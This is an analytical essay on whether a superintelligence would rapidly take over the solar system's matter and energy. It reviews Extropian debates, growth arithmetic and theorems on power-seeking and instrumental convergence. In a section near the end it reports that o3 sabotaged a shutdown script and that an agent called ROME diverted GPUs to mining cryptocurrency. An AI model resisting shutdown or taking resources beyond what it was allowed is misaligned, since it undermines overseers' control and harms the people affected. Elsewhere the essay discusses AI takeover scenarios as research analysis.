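# Would a technological Singularity rapidly reorganise all nearby matter and energy?

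## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive technological change faster than humans can follow. Most writing about it concerns minds, work and human survival. Some writers also predict that the resulting civilisation would take control of the matter and energy around it, on Earth and then across the solar system, and reorganise them for its own purposes. They estimate that this would take anywhere from days to centuries, whereas geological processes and the ageing of stars take millions or billions of years to produce changes of that size.

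The reasoning behind the Singularity goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

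The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "Singularity" the usual name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought developments previously expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive within a century. He offered only an analogy with the rise of humankind to describe the world a month or a day afterwards.

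Later writers often add a second feedback loop, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) points out that either explosion could happen without the other, and that physics must keep both finite, though perhaps with limits far above human ability.

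Both loops run inside computers. A mind could think a million times faster than a person without moving any matter outside the computer, so the claim about matter and energy needs a further step.

### From faster thinking to rearranged planets

The idea of a computer outgrowing its planet is older than Vinge's use of the word "Singularity". In Isaac Asimov's 1956 story *The Last Question*, a computer called Multivac expands with humanity's need for data processing until it moves into space and runs on sunlight. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby retold the story to open *Data Centers In Space?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, because heads of technology companies have begun to talk about putting AI computers in orbit.

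The inventor Ray Kurzweil attached dates to the idea in a 2002 Edge talk, *The Intelligent Universe*. He said computing can grow inward, by using finer structures of matter, as when engineers shrink a transistor, or outward, by using more matter. He expected inward growth to hit a barrier somewhere below the scale of atoms, which would push the expansion outward. He estimated that intelligence would nearly saturate the available matter and energy in and around the solar system within 200 years, and elsewhere in the transcript he puts this in the 22nd century. After that, he expected intelligence to spread at the speed of light.

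Kurzweil also gave a figure of 300 years for the entire universe, which he labelled a conjecture because it holds only if there are ways around the speed of light, such as wormholes. Computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold every decade, so thirty decades would multiply it by at least 10^90, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe can hold about 10^90 bits. But as Kurzweil himself remarked, that growth came mostly from smaller transistors, which do more with the same silicon. It is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly anyone could gather new material, for example by mining a moon.

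Three years later, Kurzweil (2005) gave the claim its best-known wording in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. The chapter divides history into six stages: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a last stage in which the universe "wakes up". Intelligence then "will begin to saturate the matter and energy in its midst" by reorganising them to compute as well as physical law permits. By then he was calling faster-than-light travel "highly speculative".

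### The argument of May 2002

Kurzweil's estimate of two centuries is in the middle of the range. People who shared most of his assumptions reached far shorter and far longer times, and a few of them debated the question for four days on the Extropians mailing list. In *The Tomorrow People*, written for the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) described the Extropians as libertarian optimists, with a following in California, who hoped to become immortal. Their list was also an early place for serious discussion of the Singularity, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had already debated it there with Vinge.

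The dispute began when Harvey Newstrom, a list member, suggested converting the inner 99 per cent of the Earth to computronium, matter rearranged to compute as well as physics allows, and leaving the topsoil, oceans and atmosphere alone. Eugen Leitl (2002), in *Re: Extreme camping*, argued that any dismantling must instead start at the surface, because freshly mined rock has to cool and cools fastest by radiating heat into empty space. He did not advocate overriding the people who own that surface, but he thought it "rather unavoidable" in the long run.

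Robert Bradbury expected a slower reorganisation. His *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) describes computers that would use the whole energy output of a star, but in *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (2002) he put the Earth near the bottom of the list of targets. Hollowing out the planet would remove its gravity and therefore its atmosphere. Filling the inside with computers would produce heat that had to escape, and he pictured cooling towers 100 kilometres high all over the globe. Bodies rich in carbon would be used early, starting with Titan and Triton, the large moons of Saturn and Neptune, and iron planetary cores would be used last. However clever the machines were, they would still need time to lift material against gravity and energy to carry it across the solar system. He concluded that humanity would get "at least a thousand years or so of gradual adaptation", but he didn't show how he arrived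 at that number.

Lee Corbin (2002) accepted that the Earth's core was safe for the time being, but asked why a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking) should not transform the surface within days or weeks. He wrote that in some likely scenarios people would not have a thousand minutes, let alone a thousand years.

Leitl answered with two estimates. He thought the fuel on the Earth's surface and in the top few metres of soil was enough to transform the surface radically in a few days. For the solar system, he wrote that "it will not take many years to dim the Sun", meaning that orbiting machinery would soon catch much of the Sun's light. He thought small rocks with weak gravity would be used first and the Moon soon after. He granted that there are limits to how fast anything can grow, and that building some technologies might require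 the output of a whole star.

Bradbury objected to the few-day timescale because it depended on the condition "if unopposed" and left too little time for design. A cubic nanometre can hold 10^148 different arrangements of atoms, a figure he took from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and no machine could search more than a tiny fraction of them in days.

The argument was partly about the definition of "computronium". Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition, which was circulating on the list, required the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Leitl rejected it, saying the term originally covered a family of molecular computing materials that need not be optimal. On his definition, any working design will do, so nobody has to search 10^148 arrangements. Corbin made the same point independently. They were right, since engineers do not search every possible alloy before they build a bridge.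 Yet Leitl also guessed that developing the material with 2002 technology would take about a decade of research, roughly a thousand times longer than the few days he allowed for using it. His timetable therefore depends on a superintelligence shortening that decade to almost nothing.

They agreed even less about resistance. Leitl held that the place where the Singularity happened would be so far ahead technically that it "completely rules the place", and that most unprotected people would die within hours or days. Corbin expected little conflict at the start, because the AI's makers would be pleased with it and would help. Bradbury doubted both. He argued that a very fast mind has to be compact, or signals take too long to cross it. A compact mind that does a great deal of computing uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so somebody would notice. He also doubted that the machine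 would easily outrun people determined to unplug it, because humans readily sacrifice themselves for their group. He thought a sensible AI would leave for space early and grow there.

Corbin and Leitl disagreed even about the direction of growth. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so a few kilometres is a long way for a mind running at electronic speeds. Corbin inferred that only nearby matter would count at first and that the other planets would be hopelessly remote. Leitl replied that Corbin was imagining a single individual, when there would be a population. Populations spread because the members that reproduce leave more descendants. The members don't need a grand plan, or any use for the far side of the solar system other than having offspring there.

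These believers in the Singularity gave estimates ranging from a few days to a thousand years, a difference of more than 100,000 times. Some of that gap exists because the estimates were for different objects. For the planets alone, Leitl expected "not many years" and Bradbury a thousand. Those estimates differ by a factor of perhaps a hundred, which is still enormous for people who accepted the same physics.

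The two men's positions also changed over time. Three years earlier, Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE: Economic Benefit of Manned Space Stations*, had told the same list that taking Mercury apart and capturing the Sun's whole output would take about 11 days. Leitl was the doubter then, and called the figure "awfully swift". Bradbury's estimate assumed that solar collectors would beam power down to Mercury, where machines would use it to make more collectors, and that nanotechnology would keep the doubling times short. Leitl objected that the planet's surface could tolerate only so much incoming energy. Bradbury thought the problem had solutions but conceded that it needed deeper calculation.

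### Three scales

Much of the confusion clears when each estimate stands next to the thing it is an estimate of.

| Source | What changes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leitl, 2002 | Earth's surface and the top few metres of soil | a few days |
| Bradbury, 1999 | Mercury | about 11 days |
| Leitl, 2002 | Enough small bodies to dim the Sun | "not many years" |
| Bradbury, 1999 | All the planets except Saturn and Jupiter | about 12 years |
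| Bradbury, 1999 | Saturn; Jupiter | about 60 years; about 600 years |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Nearly all usable matter and energy in the solar system | within 200 years |
| Bradbury, 2002 | The planets, while humanity adapts | at least 1,000 years |

The Earth's surface is the easiest case because it is a thin layer, it is already within reach, and nobody has to lift it off the planet. The outcome there depends on how fast machines can spread and how much heat the surface can shed.

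At the scale of the solar system, gravity and distance limit how quickly matter can be reorganised. Almost all the mass is in the Sun and the giant planets, and pulling any of it free takes a vast amount of energy. Reorganisation could therefore be rapid on the surface but not on Jupiter. Bradbury's 1999 figures range from 11 days to 600 years, depending on the body.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation could expand, and there is no known way around it. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, and the far side of the galaxy is tens of thousands of light-years away. A civilisation could start expanding across the galaxy early, but it could not finish within centuries.

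### Twenty-eight doublings

All the short estimates rely on exponential growth, in which machines build more machines, which then build even more. The important number is the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large.

All the buildings, roads, machines and other things people have made that are still standing weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, or 1.1 × 10^15 kg. Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10^23 kg, which is 300 million times as much. Doubling something 28 times multiplies it by about 270 million, so an industry that started with the mass of all human artefacts would need about 28 doublings to reach the mass of Mercury. If nothing interfered, that would take 28 years at one doubling a year, or 13 months at one a fortnight.

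Most of the change comes at the end. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. In the fortnightly version of the Mercury example, more than 99 per cent of the planet is still untouched after nine months, and nearly all of it goes in the last 14 weeks.

The industry's starting size affects the schedule much less than its doubling time does. An industry that began with a single tonne of machinery would need another 40 doublings to catch up with everything humans have built, which would add about a year and a half at one doubling a fortnight. Lengthening the doubling time from a fortnight to a year would make the whole schedule 26 times longer.

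The weak point is the condition "if nothing interferes". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle describe the ideal case, in which each machine starts to copy itself as soon as it is complete, so there are two machines after one cycle and four after two. On flat ground this doubling soon stops, because a machine with neighbours on every side has nowhere to put a copy. They show that after a few generations only the machines at the edge of the colony can still build. The population then grows with the square of the number of cycles.

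A colony of six-sided machines that adds one complete ring per cycle contains 3n² + 3n + 1 machines after n cycles. At a fortnight per cycle, it would take about 380 years (10,000 cycles) to grow 300-million-fold, compared with 13 months (28 cycles) for free doubling. This slow growth is why Leitl complained that a planet's surface holds growth back, and why he emphasised machines that travel and start colonies on fresh ground.

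A worse problem with extrapolation is that trends can stop. The Extropians discussed a projection that growth in silicon-wafer production could surround the Sun with microprocessors within 300 years. Finney (1999) replied that the same method, applied to horses in the 19th century, would have predicted a Sun surrounded by horse manure.

Still, even the slow answers are quick compared with the natural timescale. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* gives the Earth's biosphere on the order of a billion more years and a civilisation settled in the solar system about 5 billion, roughly the time the Sun has left. Bradbury's thousand years is one five-millionth of that.

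### What has to be true

Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, or people who actively prevent it. The claim about matter and energy depends on more conditions. The 2002 argument already involved five of them, and they can fail separately.

- The civilisation has to want the resources. Leitl thought reproduction was motive enough. If a superintelligence is content with what it has, or prefers to leave the planets alone, the speed of its machines is beside the point.
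- It has to invent the machines soon. This is the gap between Leitl's decade of research and his few days, and a delay here postpones the start without slowing what follows.
- The machines have to multiply quickly. Doubling times of a fortnight and of a year give very different histories, and growth confined to an edge gives a different one again.
- Physics has to permit the pace. Heat, gravity and travel time can each set a minimum that better design does not remove, and they bind at different points on the Earth's surface and on Jupiter.
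- Nothing must stop it. Opposition could come from people, from their governments or from rival machines, and it would be most effective early, while the new industry is still small enough to switch off.

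## Arguments that a superintelligence would want all the resources in reach

The motive Eugen Leitl gives for taking planets apart is reproduction, which requires a population. Another argument applies even to a single machine that never copies itself. Almost any large aim is easier to achieve with more energy and matter, so a superintelligence would want both, whatever else it wanted. Energy and matter would be instrumental goals, wanted as a means to other aims, much as people want money.

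The AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote the first well-known version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He predicted that, unless designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies, sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect themselves, guard their aims against change, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives.

A machine that has an aim in the outside world, and chooses the actions it expects to serve that aim best, has a reason to acquire energy and matter. It can turn them into computers, factories, spacecraft or defences, which give it more actions to choose from. If the aim is open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, more resources always allow a better result, so the machine keeps collecting them as long as it gains more than it uses up in the process. It doesn't need to value ownership or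 dislike anyone living where the resources are. A machine that calculated pi and one that made paperclips might both start by building solar collectors, even though their aims are different.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012 and 2014. He held that high intelligence can go with more or less any aim, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would have sensible or moderate aims. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* recounts Bostrom's view that even a superintelligence interested only in pi would often have reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources, which include human beings. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had imagined a similar case, in which a machine sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the Earth into computers to do it.

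The argument depends heavily on the word "unlimited", because it needs an aim too large for ordinary industry on Earth to satisfy. Gallow describes a machine whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk, so an aim like this gives the machine no reason to go to Mercury for them.

### What a region is worth to an agent that doesn't care about it

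*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent in a universe made up of regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. It assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if all of that region's states have the same value to it.

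Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in the region where people live. Suppose also that some plan for that region would return more resources than it used, as a solar panel eventually returns more energy than went into making it, and that the surplus would let the agent reach a higher total score elsewhere than it could without taking anything from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the human region, because a plan that leaves the region alone can't reach the higher score, and the state of the region itself doesn't affect the score.

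If the agent cares a little about what happens in the region, it needs a larger surplus to justify taking the resources there. Let d be the difference in value, for the agent, between the best and worst things that could happen in the region. If the surplus adds more than d to the total value elsewhere, every optimal plan takes the resources.

Their worked example is a universe made of bits, each a nought or a one. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which destroys the bit permanently, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many ones as possible, and cares about some regions more than others. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough noughts to flip elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it does care, it flips or burns the noughts there, leaving at most one nought. In both cases, people who lived in the region and liked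 its mixture of noughts and ones would lose that mixture.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then apply the model to the Earth. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds an average of about 100 million joules of chemical energy, equal to about ten days of sunlight. They argue that an agent would take this energy even though space holds far more, because it would take both if it could, unless stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields.

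The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises assume a lot. The agent in the example can always use one more unit of energy, and it finds the best of all possible plans, which no real machine can do. Also, only the final state has any value, so the agent gains nothing by reaching it in a decade instead of a billion years. The model therefore supports the conclusion that the agent would take everything eventually, but it would need another reason to hurry, such as a rival or sunlight that goes to waste while it waits.

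### Counting options

A different group of theorems concerns options instead of resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study a machine in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects the largest discounted total. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions, of

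(1 − γ)/γ × (V(s) − R(s))

where V(s) is the largest total the machine can collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward at s itself, which they subtract because the machine can no longer influence it. Say the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A machine that is switched off stays in one state for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. A machine that can pick the better of two states and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

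The proof of what "most" reward functions favour takes any reward function and shuffles its rewards among the states in every possible way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a form of survival is best in the other four. If there were a thousand ways to survive and one way to die, the ratio would be a thousand to one.

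Turner and colleagues prove that, in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. They also prove that machines which maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such machines would gather matter and energy.

Keeping options open can also be a reason to leave things alone. Turner and colleagues infer that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would reduce the options available. Similarly, a machine that takes Mercury apart gains energy and building material but gives up every future in which Mercury is still a planet. Working out which choice leaves more options would require listing all the possible states of the solar system, which nobody can do.

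### Imperfect agents and agents with modest aims

The theorems so far assume that agents act perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption. Suppose a decision procedure picks an outcome from a small set. They call it retargetable if reshuffling its settings, for instance by swapping two rewards, would make it pick from a larger set instead. They prove that such a procedure favours the larger set under most of its settings.

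The condition is easy to meet. Machines that choose at random, learn from trial and error, or accept any outcome above some threshold all meet it. A machine fails to meet it if it does the same thing whatever its settings, or if it is too weak to reach the larger set. DQN, a game-playing program from 2015, never found its way out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could have sent it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since people can apply a useful method to many different tasks.

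The machines that accept any outcome above a threshold matter most here, because enough resources would satisfy their aims. The theorem covers them only weakly. If most of the good-enough outcomes lie on the side with more options, a machine that picks among them at random will usually end up on that side, but not because it prefers more resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, too, a machine has no reason to seek extra resources once they stop raising the total. Stripping the region may still be one of the optimal plans, but it is no longer the only one.

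It is less clear whether a real machine would ever decide it had enough. One that wants exactly one paperclip could still use a planet's worth of material to check that the paperclip exists and guard it against accidents, if it values every tiny gain in certainty and has no reason to save effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also warn that a machine that accepts any good-enough plan may choose to build a second, more ambitious machine. A modest goal is therefore not sufficient unless the machine also finds it worthwhile to stop.

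### Useful things that agents don't pursue

More money would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become billionaires and even fewer rob banks. Gallow uses the example of billionaires to distinguish what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue, since pursuing something has downsides and can fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the example of bank robbery to show that agents usually have several aims, and that people's other aims keep them from robbing banks for money.

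Gallow tests the argument on an agent with random desires. Every way the world could turn out gets a random value, independent of the others and with the same average. In any single choice between two actions, this agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would make it rich. But it tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. In many situations it also tends to preserve its own desires, and when it has a series of choices to make, it leans towards moves that lead to more choices later.

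Suppose a superintelligence could win one of ten different prizes. It can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It takes today's only if that is its favourite of the ten, so it waits nine times out of ten. Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, and points out that a superintelligence can be more likely to do something without being likely to do it.

This is a fair objection to the strong claim that random aims lead to resource-gathering by logic alone. But the even odds come from single choices, where resources cannot be used later, and later use is the reason to gather them. The random desires are also very strange. An agent with them would care about countless unconnected details of history, such as whether it had paused calculating pi to collect atoms, and nobody is trying to build such an agent. This strangeness weakens both sides equally, because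 the theorems in favour of power-seeking also rely on counting over shuffled aims.

Thorstad objects to the way the theorem counts options. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible machine would presumably see that these states are much alike and treat them as one. But then it matters very little that the original model represented shutdown as a single state, even though the theorem's result depended on that choice.

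Thorstad also doubts that shuffling the values assigned to different outcomes reveals much about a real agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed, because upbringing, like an AI's training, does not assign values at random.

Thorstad disputes the claim that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Moral scruples are a strong reason to doubt that claim, but a weaker reason to doubt that AIs would take resources from most of the solar system, since nobody lives in places like Mercury. Similarly, a person who would never rob a bank may happily pick up a coin in an empty desert. An AI that learned moral restraint in training could therefore leave the Earth alone and still use the asteroids.

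Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. He compares the situations an agent could move into by what it could bring about from each one, counting the probabilities it could give to outcomes as well as the outcomes it could guarantee. If one situation offers everything another does and extends the agent's options in every direction, then any agent that maximises expected value and isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers it. Having extra energy is plausibly such a situation, because energy helps with nearly everything.

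Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank all the options and still predict what agents with unknown aims will do. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four and leaves the others at one in twelve each. An agent that finds nine outcomes excellent and one dreadful would choose the first option to rule out the dreadful one, while an agent that finds only one outcome worth having would choose the second, because it gives that outcome a one-in-four chance instead of one in nine.

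The argument becomes strong again when an agent could gain near-absolute power. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless they could already expect something very good without it, or they stood to lose a great deal by trying. Tarsney thinks the argument may have relatively little predictive power in a crowded world, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

### Growth by selection

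The argument from competition applies when there are many actors, and it needs no assumption about what most of them want. Suppose 99 per cent of a civilisation's wealth belongs to members who are content with what they have, and 1 per cent belongs to members who double their holdings every year. After seven years the expanders own more than everyone else combined, and after 17 years they own 99.9 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind and the contented members have lost nothing.

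The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to interstellar travel in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Nothing travels faster than light, so the colonists at the edge of an expanding wave are descended from those who kept up the pace. Colonists who paused to conserve the resources at each stop would fall behind, and others would reach the next stop first. Hanson used this selection effect to predict how colonists at the frontier would behave without guessing what advanced civilisations value.

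Rivalry can have the same effect inside a single solar system. A state that would otherwise be happy with what it has may still build solar collectors out of Mercury because it fears what its neighbour will own in ten years, and collectors built for defence use just as much of the planet as any others.

Selection of this kind requires unclaimed resources, freedom to take them, and successors that inherit the tendency to expand. A single dominant actor can remove that freedom. If it controls every launch site, the outcome depends on its own aims, which may be modest. An agreement among many actors can also remove the freedom, for example by giving every asteroid an owner and punishing trespassers.

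An agreement to limit expansion would be hard to enforce. In the example above, the expanders overtake the contented majority in less than seven years, or in about three months if holdings double every fortnight. Enforcers would therefore have to catch cheats while they are small, everywhere a cheat could start. Enforcement would also have to last, because one successful escape would restart the expansion somewhere nobody is watching.

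The instrumental argument is strongest when one actor can win outright, and the argument from competition is strongest when none can, so each partly makes up for the other's weakness. Neither would apply if a dominant actor or a binding alliance had only modest aims. Whether a superintelligence would have its own reasons to hold back or turn inward is a separate question.

### The Earth's sunlight

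A civilisation could want most of the solar system's resources and still leave a small part alone. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. It is unclear whether a superintelligence that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would leave a gap to let that light reach the Earth.

In a 2024 essay called *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not give up even the tiny fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. He compared the superintelligence to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was about 170 billion dollars. The same fraction of that fortune is 77 dollars, and Arnault won't give you 77 dollars just because he would hardly miss it.

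Yudkowsky is right that being a small share of the total isn't a reason to give something away. The agent will weigh what the light is worth to it against whatever it values about a living Earth, and the light's worth depends on how quickly extra energy loses its value. The table below shows how much four kinds of agent would lose by giving up the light, on a scale where having the Sun's whole output is worth 1. For the agent that values doublings, having one Earth's worth of sunlight is worth 0.

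| How the agent values energy | Value it loses by leaving the Earth its light |
|---|---|
| Linearly: every extra unit is worth the same | 4.5 parts in ten billion |
| By doublings: every doubling is worth the same | about 0.2 parts in ten billion |
| Quickly levelling off: one Earth's worth of sunlight already gives it half of the full value | about 2 parts in ten billion billion |
| Up to a limit that it has already passed | nothing |

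Diminishing returns alone do not protect the Earth. An agent that cares nothing for the planet will still take even light of very little value, if that value exceeds the value of the resources needed to collect it. But with diminishing returns, a much fainter concern for the Earth is enough for the agent to spare it. An agent with linear returns needs to value a living Earth at roughly one two-billionth of everything it wants, while the threshold for an agent whose returns level off quickly is a few billion times lower.

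One year of the Sun's output is about 2 parts in ten billion of what it will give off in its remaining 5 billion years. A patient agent that values energy linearly would lose about as much by leaving the Earth in sunlight permanently as by starting the whole project a little over two years late.

These figures are all for a finished project, and sparing the Earth would be a much greater sacrifice at the beginning. While all industry is still on the Earth, the planet's sunlight, rock and water are nearly everything within reach. Sparing the surface at that stage means building more slowly or moving out early, which could set industry back several doublings when doublings matter most. Later, leaving a gap in the collectors would not be enough to protect the Earth, because they would give off heat in all directions and somebody would have to shield the planet from it.

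Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't rely on trade with a superintelligence to secure the sunlight they need. David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's view, this result doesn't guarantee that the weaker party gets enough to live on or that the stronger one won't seize its land. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model likewise trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

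A superintelligence that left the Earth's sunlight to humans would also give up about 170,000 terawatts, or more than 20 megawatts for each person alive. For trade to justify this, each person's work would have to be worth more than whatever machines could do with 20 megawatts. Trade protects people best while they are still strong enough to refuse, so they would have to make any bargain early and in a form that the superintelligence couldn't break later.

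The better reply, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that an AI which cared about people even slightly might well spare them, because doing so would take so few resources. Companies train their models on human writing and to win human approval, which gives some reason to expect at least a trace of concern. Nate Soares has answered that the concern would have to be for the right thing, since an AI might care about something close to humanity, such as simulated minds that are easier to please, and use the sunlight for them.

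The form of an agent's concern for humanity matters as much as its strength. In the universe of bits, the agent cares about a region by giving each bit there a certain weight. If the weight is low, the agent does better by burning the bits and spending the energy in places it cares about more, so slight concern of this kind protects nobody. But an agent could instead place a fixed value on humanity's survival, which a second or third humanity would not increase. If that value is more than 4.5 parts in ten billion of the total, the agent leaves the Earth its sunlight, even if it otherwise values resources linearly.

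This sort of generosity would hardly hurt an expander's ability to compete. If it gave up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its growth at every doubling, it would be only about 3 parts in a hundred million behind its rivals after a hundred doublings. The danger is a rival with no concern for people. The kind expander would then have to guard the Earth as well as spare it, which may take far more resources than giving up the light.

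Yudkowsky's answer is therefore right about an agent that doesn't care at all about a living Earth and can take it with little effort, but the answer doesn't follow for an agent that cares a little in the right way. The theorems don't determine which of the two training would produce.

### Tests of current AI models

Experiments on existing models offer a little evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to speed up the research by giving everyone tumours, explaining that the aim was to save lives. The exchange shows that the model understood the purpose of the instruction, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

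Models' behaviour is less reassuring when they can act. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. The model often sabotaged the script, but did so far less often when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This fits the prediction that survival is useful for almost any task, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training had rewarded the model for getting past obstacles.

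The closest case to resource-seeking involved ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training by trial and error. The team reported that the agent had diverted some of its graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, though nothing in its tasks called for this. A single incident can't show how common the behaviour is, or whether the agent wanted the proceeds for anything.

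The theorems also may not apply to systems like these. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems would treat human override as a cost, lists the settings in which researchers have so far proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and small grid worlds. According to the paper, it is not yet known whether the most advanced models represent shutdown internally as a cost. Alexander Turner, the lead researcher behind the theorem on optimal policies, has argued that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximise the reward used to train them.

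The o3 and ROME incidents involved a script and some processors that were already within the models' reach. Neither incident shows whether a model's demand for energy would level off as its supply grew, and how much a superintelligence would lose by leaving the Earth its sunlight depends on that.

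## Arguments that it would hold back or wait

A superintelligence could value energy and matter highly and still leave the planets as they are, either permanently or for a very long time. Most arguments for this come from writing about the Fermi paradox, which is that the galaxy is old enough for a civilisation to have crossed it many times, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. Restraint would explain this only if nearly every civilisation practised it. For the solar system to be left alone, only the actors who can reach Mercury would have to hold back, and there may be only one of them after a Singularity.

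### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to shrink. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) compares the universe to a growing organism. Identical twins differ in many small ways but pass through the same main stages of development. Smart thinks civilisations are also mostly unpredictable but share a few built-in trends, above all towards smaller, denser and more efficient systems. A civilisation that followed this trend to the end would live in something like a black hole.

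Smart argues that black holes would be ideal for computing and harvesting energy. They would also act as a kind of time machine into the future, since time passes more slowly near them. In Centauri Dreams' *the goodness of the universe* (2021), he adds that civilisations there might be able to connect almost instantly and compare what they had learned. This would give them a reason not to send out messages or probes, because a young civilisation that copied an older one's science would have less of its own to contribute.

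Miniaturisation is a real trend, but it doesn't imply that total energy use will fall. As its computers improved, a civilisation with a fixed amount of thinking to do would need less energy, but one that wanted to think as much as possible would use the saved energy to run more computers. Almost all the power available nearby comes from the Sun.

The civilisation would also have to find or make its black hole. The nearest known one is more than 1,500 light-years away, and one with a radius of just 9 millimetres contains as much mass as the Earth. A civilisation that made its own would probably use up far more of its surroundings than one that built solar collectors. Smart predicts that astronomers will find unusually few planets with signs of life in the part of the galaxy where the oldest civilisations arose, so he does not seem to expect their home planets to survive unchanged.

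Smart describes civilisations that stay in ordinary space as developmental failures, and expects them to be very rare. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *an optimistic solution to the fermi paradox* pointed out that the visible universe would still be "there for the taking" by any intelligence that didn't turn inward. The same is true inside one solar system. If 99 factions out of 100 retreat into tiny computers, the last one could still take Mercury.

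The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) makes a more modest case for staying compact. *Against the Empire* contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which perfects what it has. Ćirković argues that the urge to spread comes from natural selection, so minds without genes or children would lose it. A large territory also makes computing less efficient, and a digital world is easier to shape to one's wishes than a physical one. The city-state wouldn't have to move when its star ran out of fuel. Fusion releases less than 1 per cent of a star's mass as energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of the burnt-out remnant could supply at least ten times as much.

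Ćirković's point about natural selection is weaker than it looks, because selection also favours self-copying programs, which need no genes. More importantly, he argues only against an interstellar empire. The city-state he offers as an alternative uses all the energy of its home planetary system, so it would still transform everything between Mercury and Neptune.

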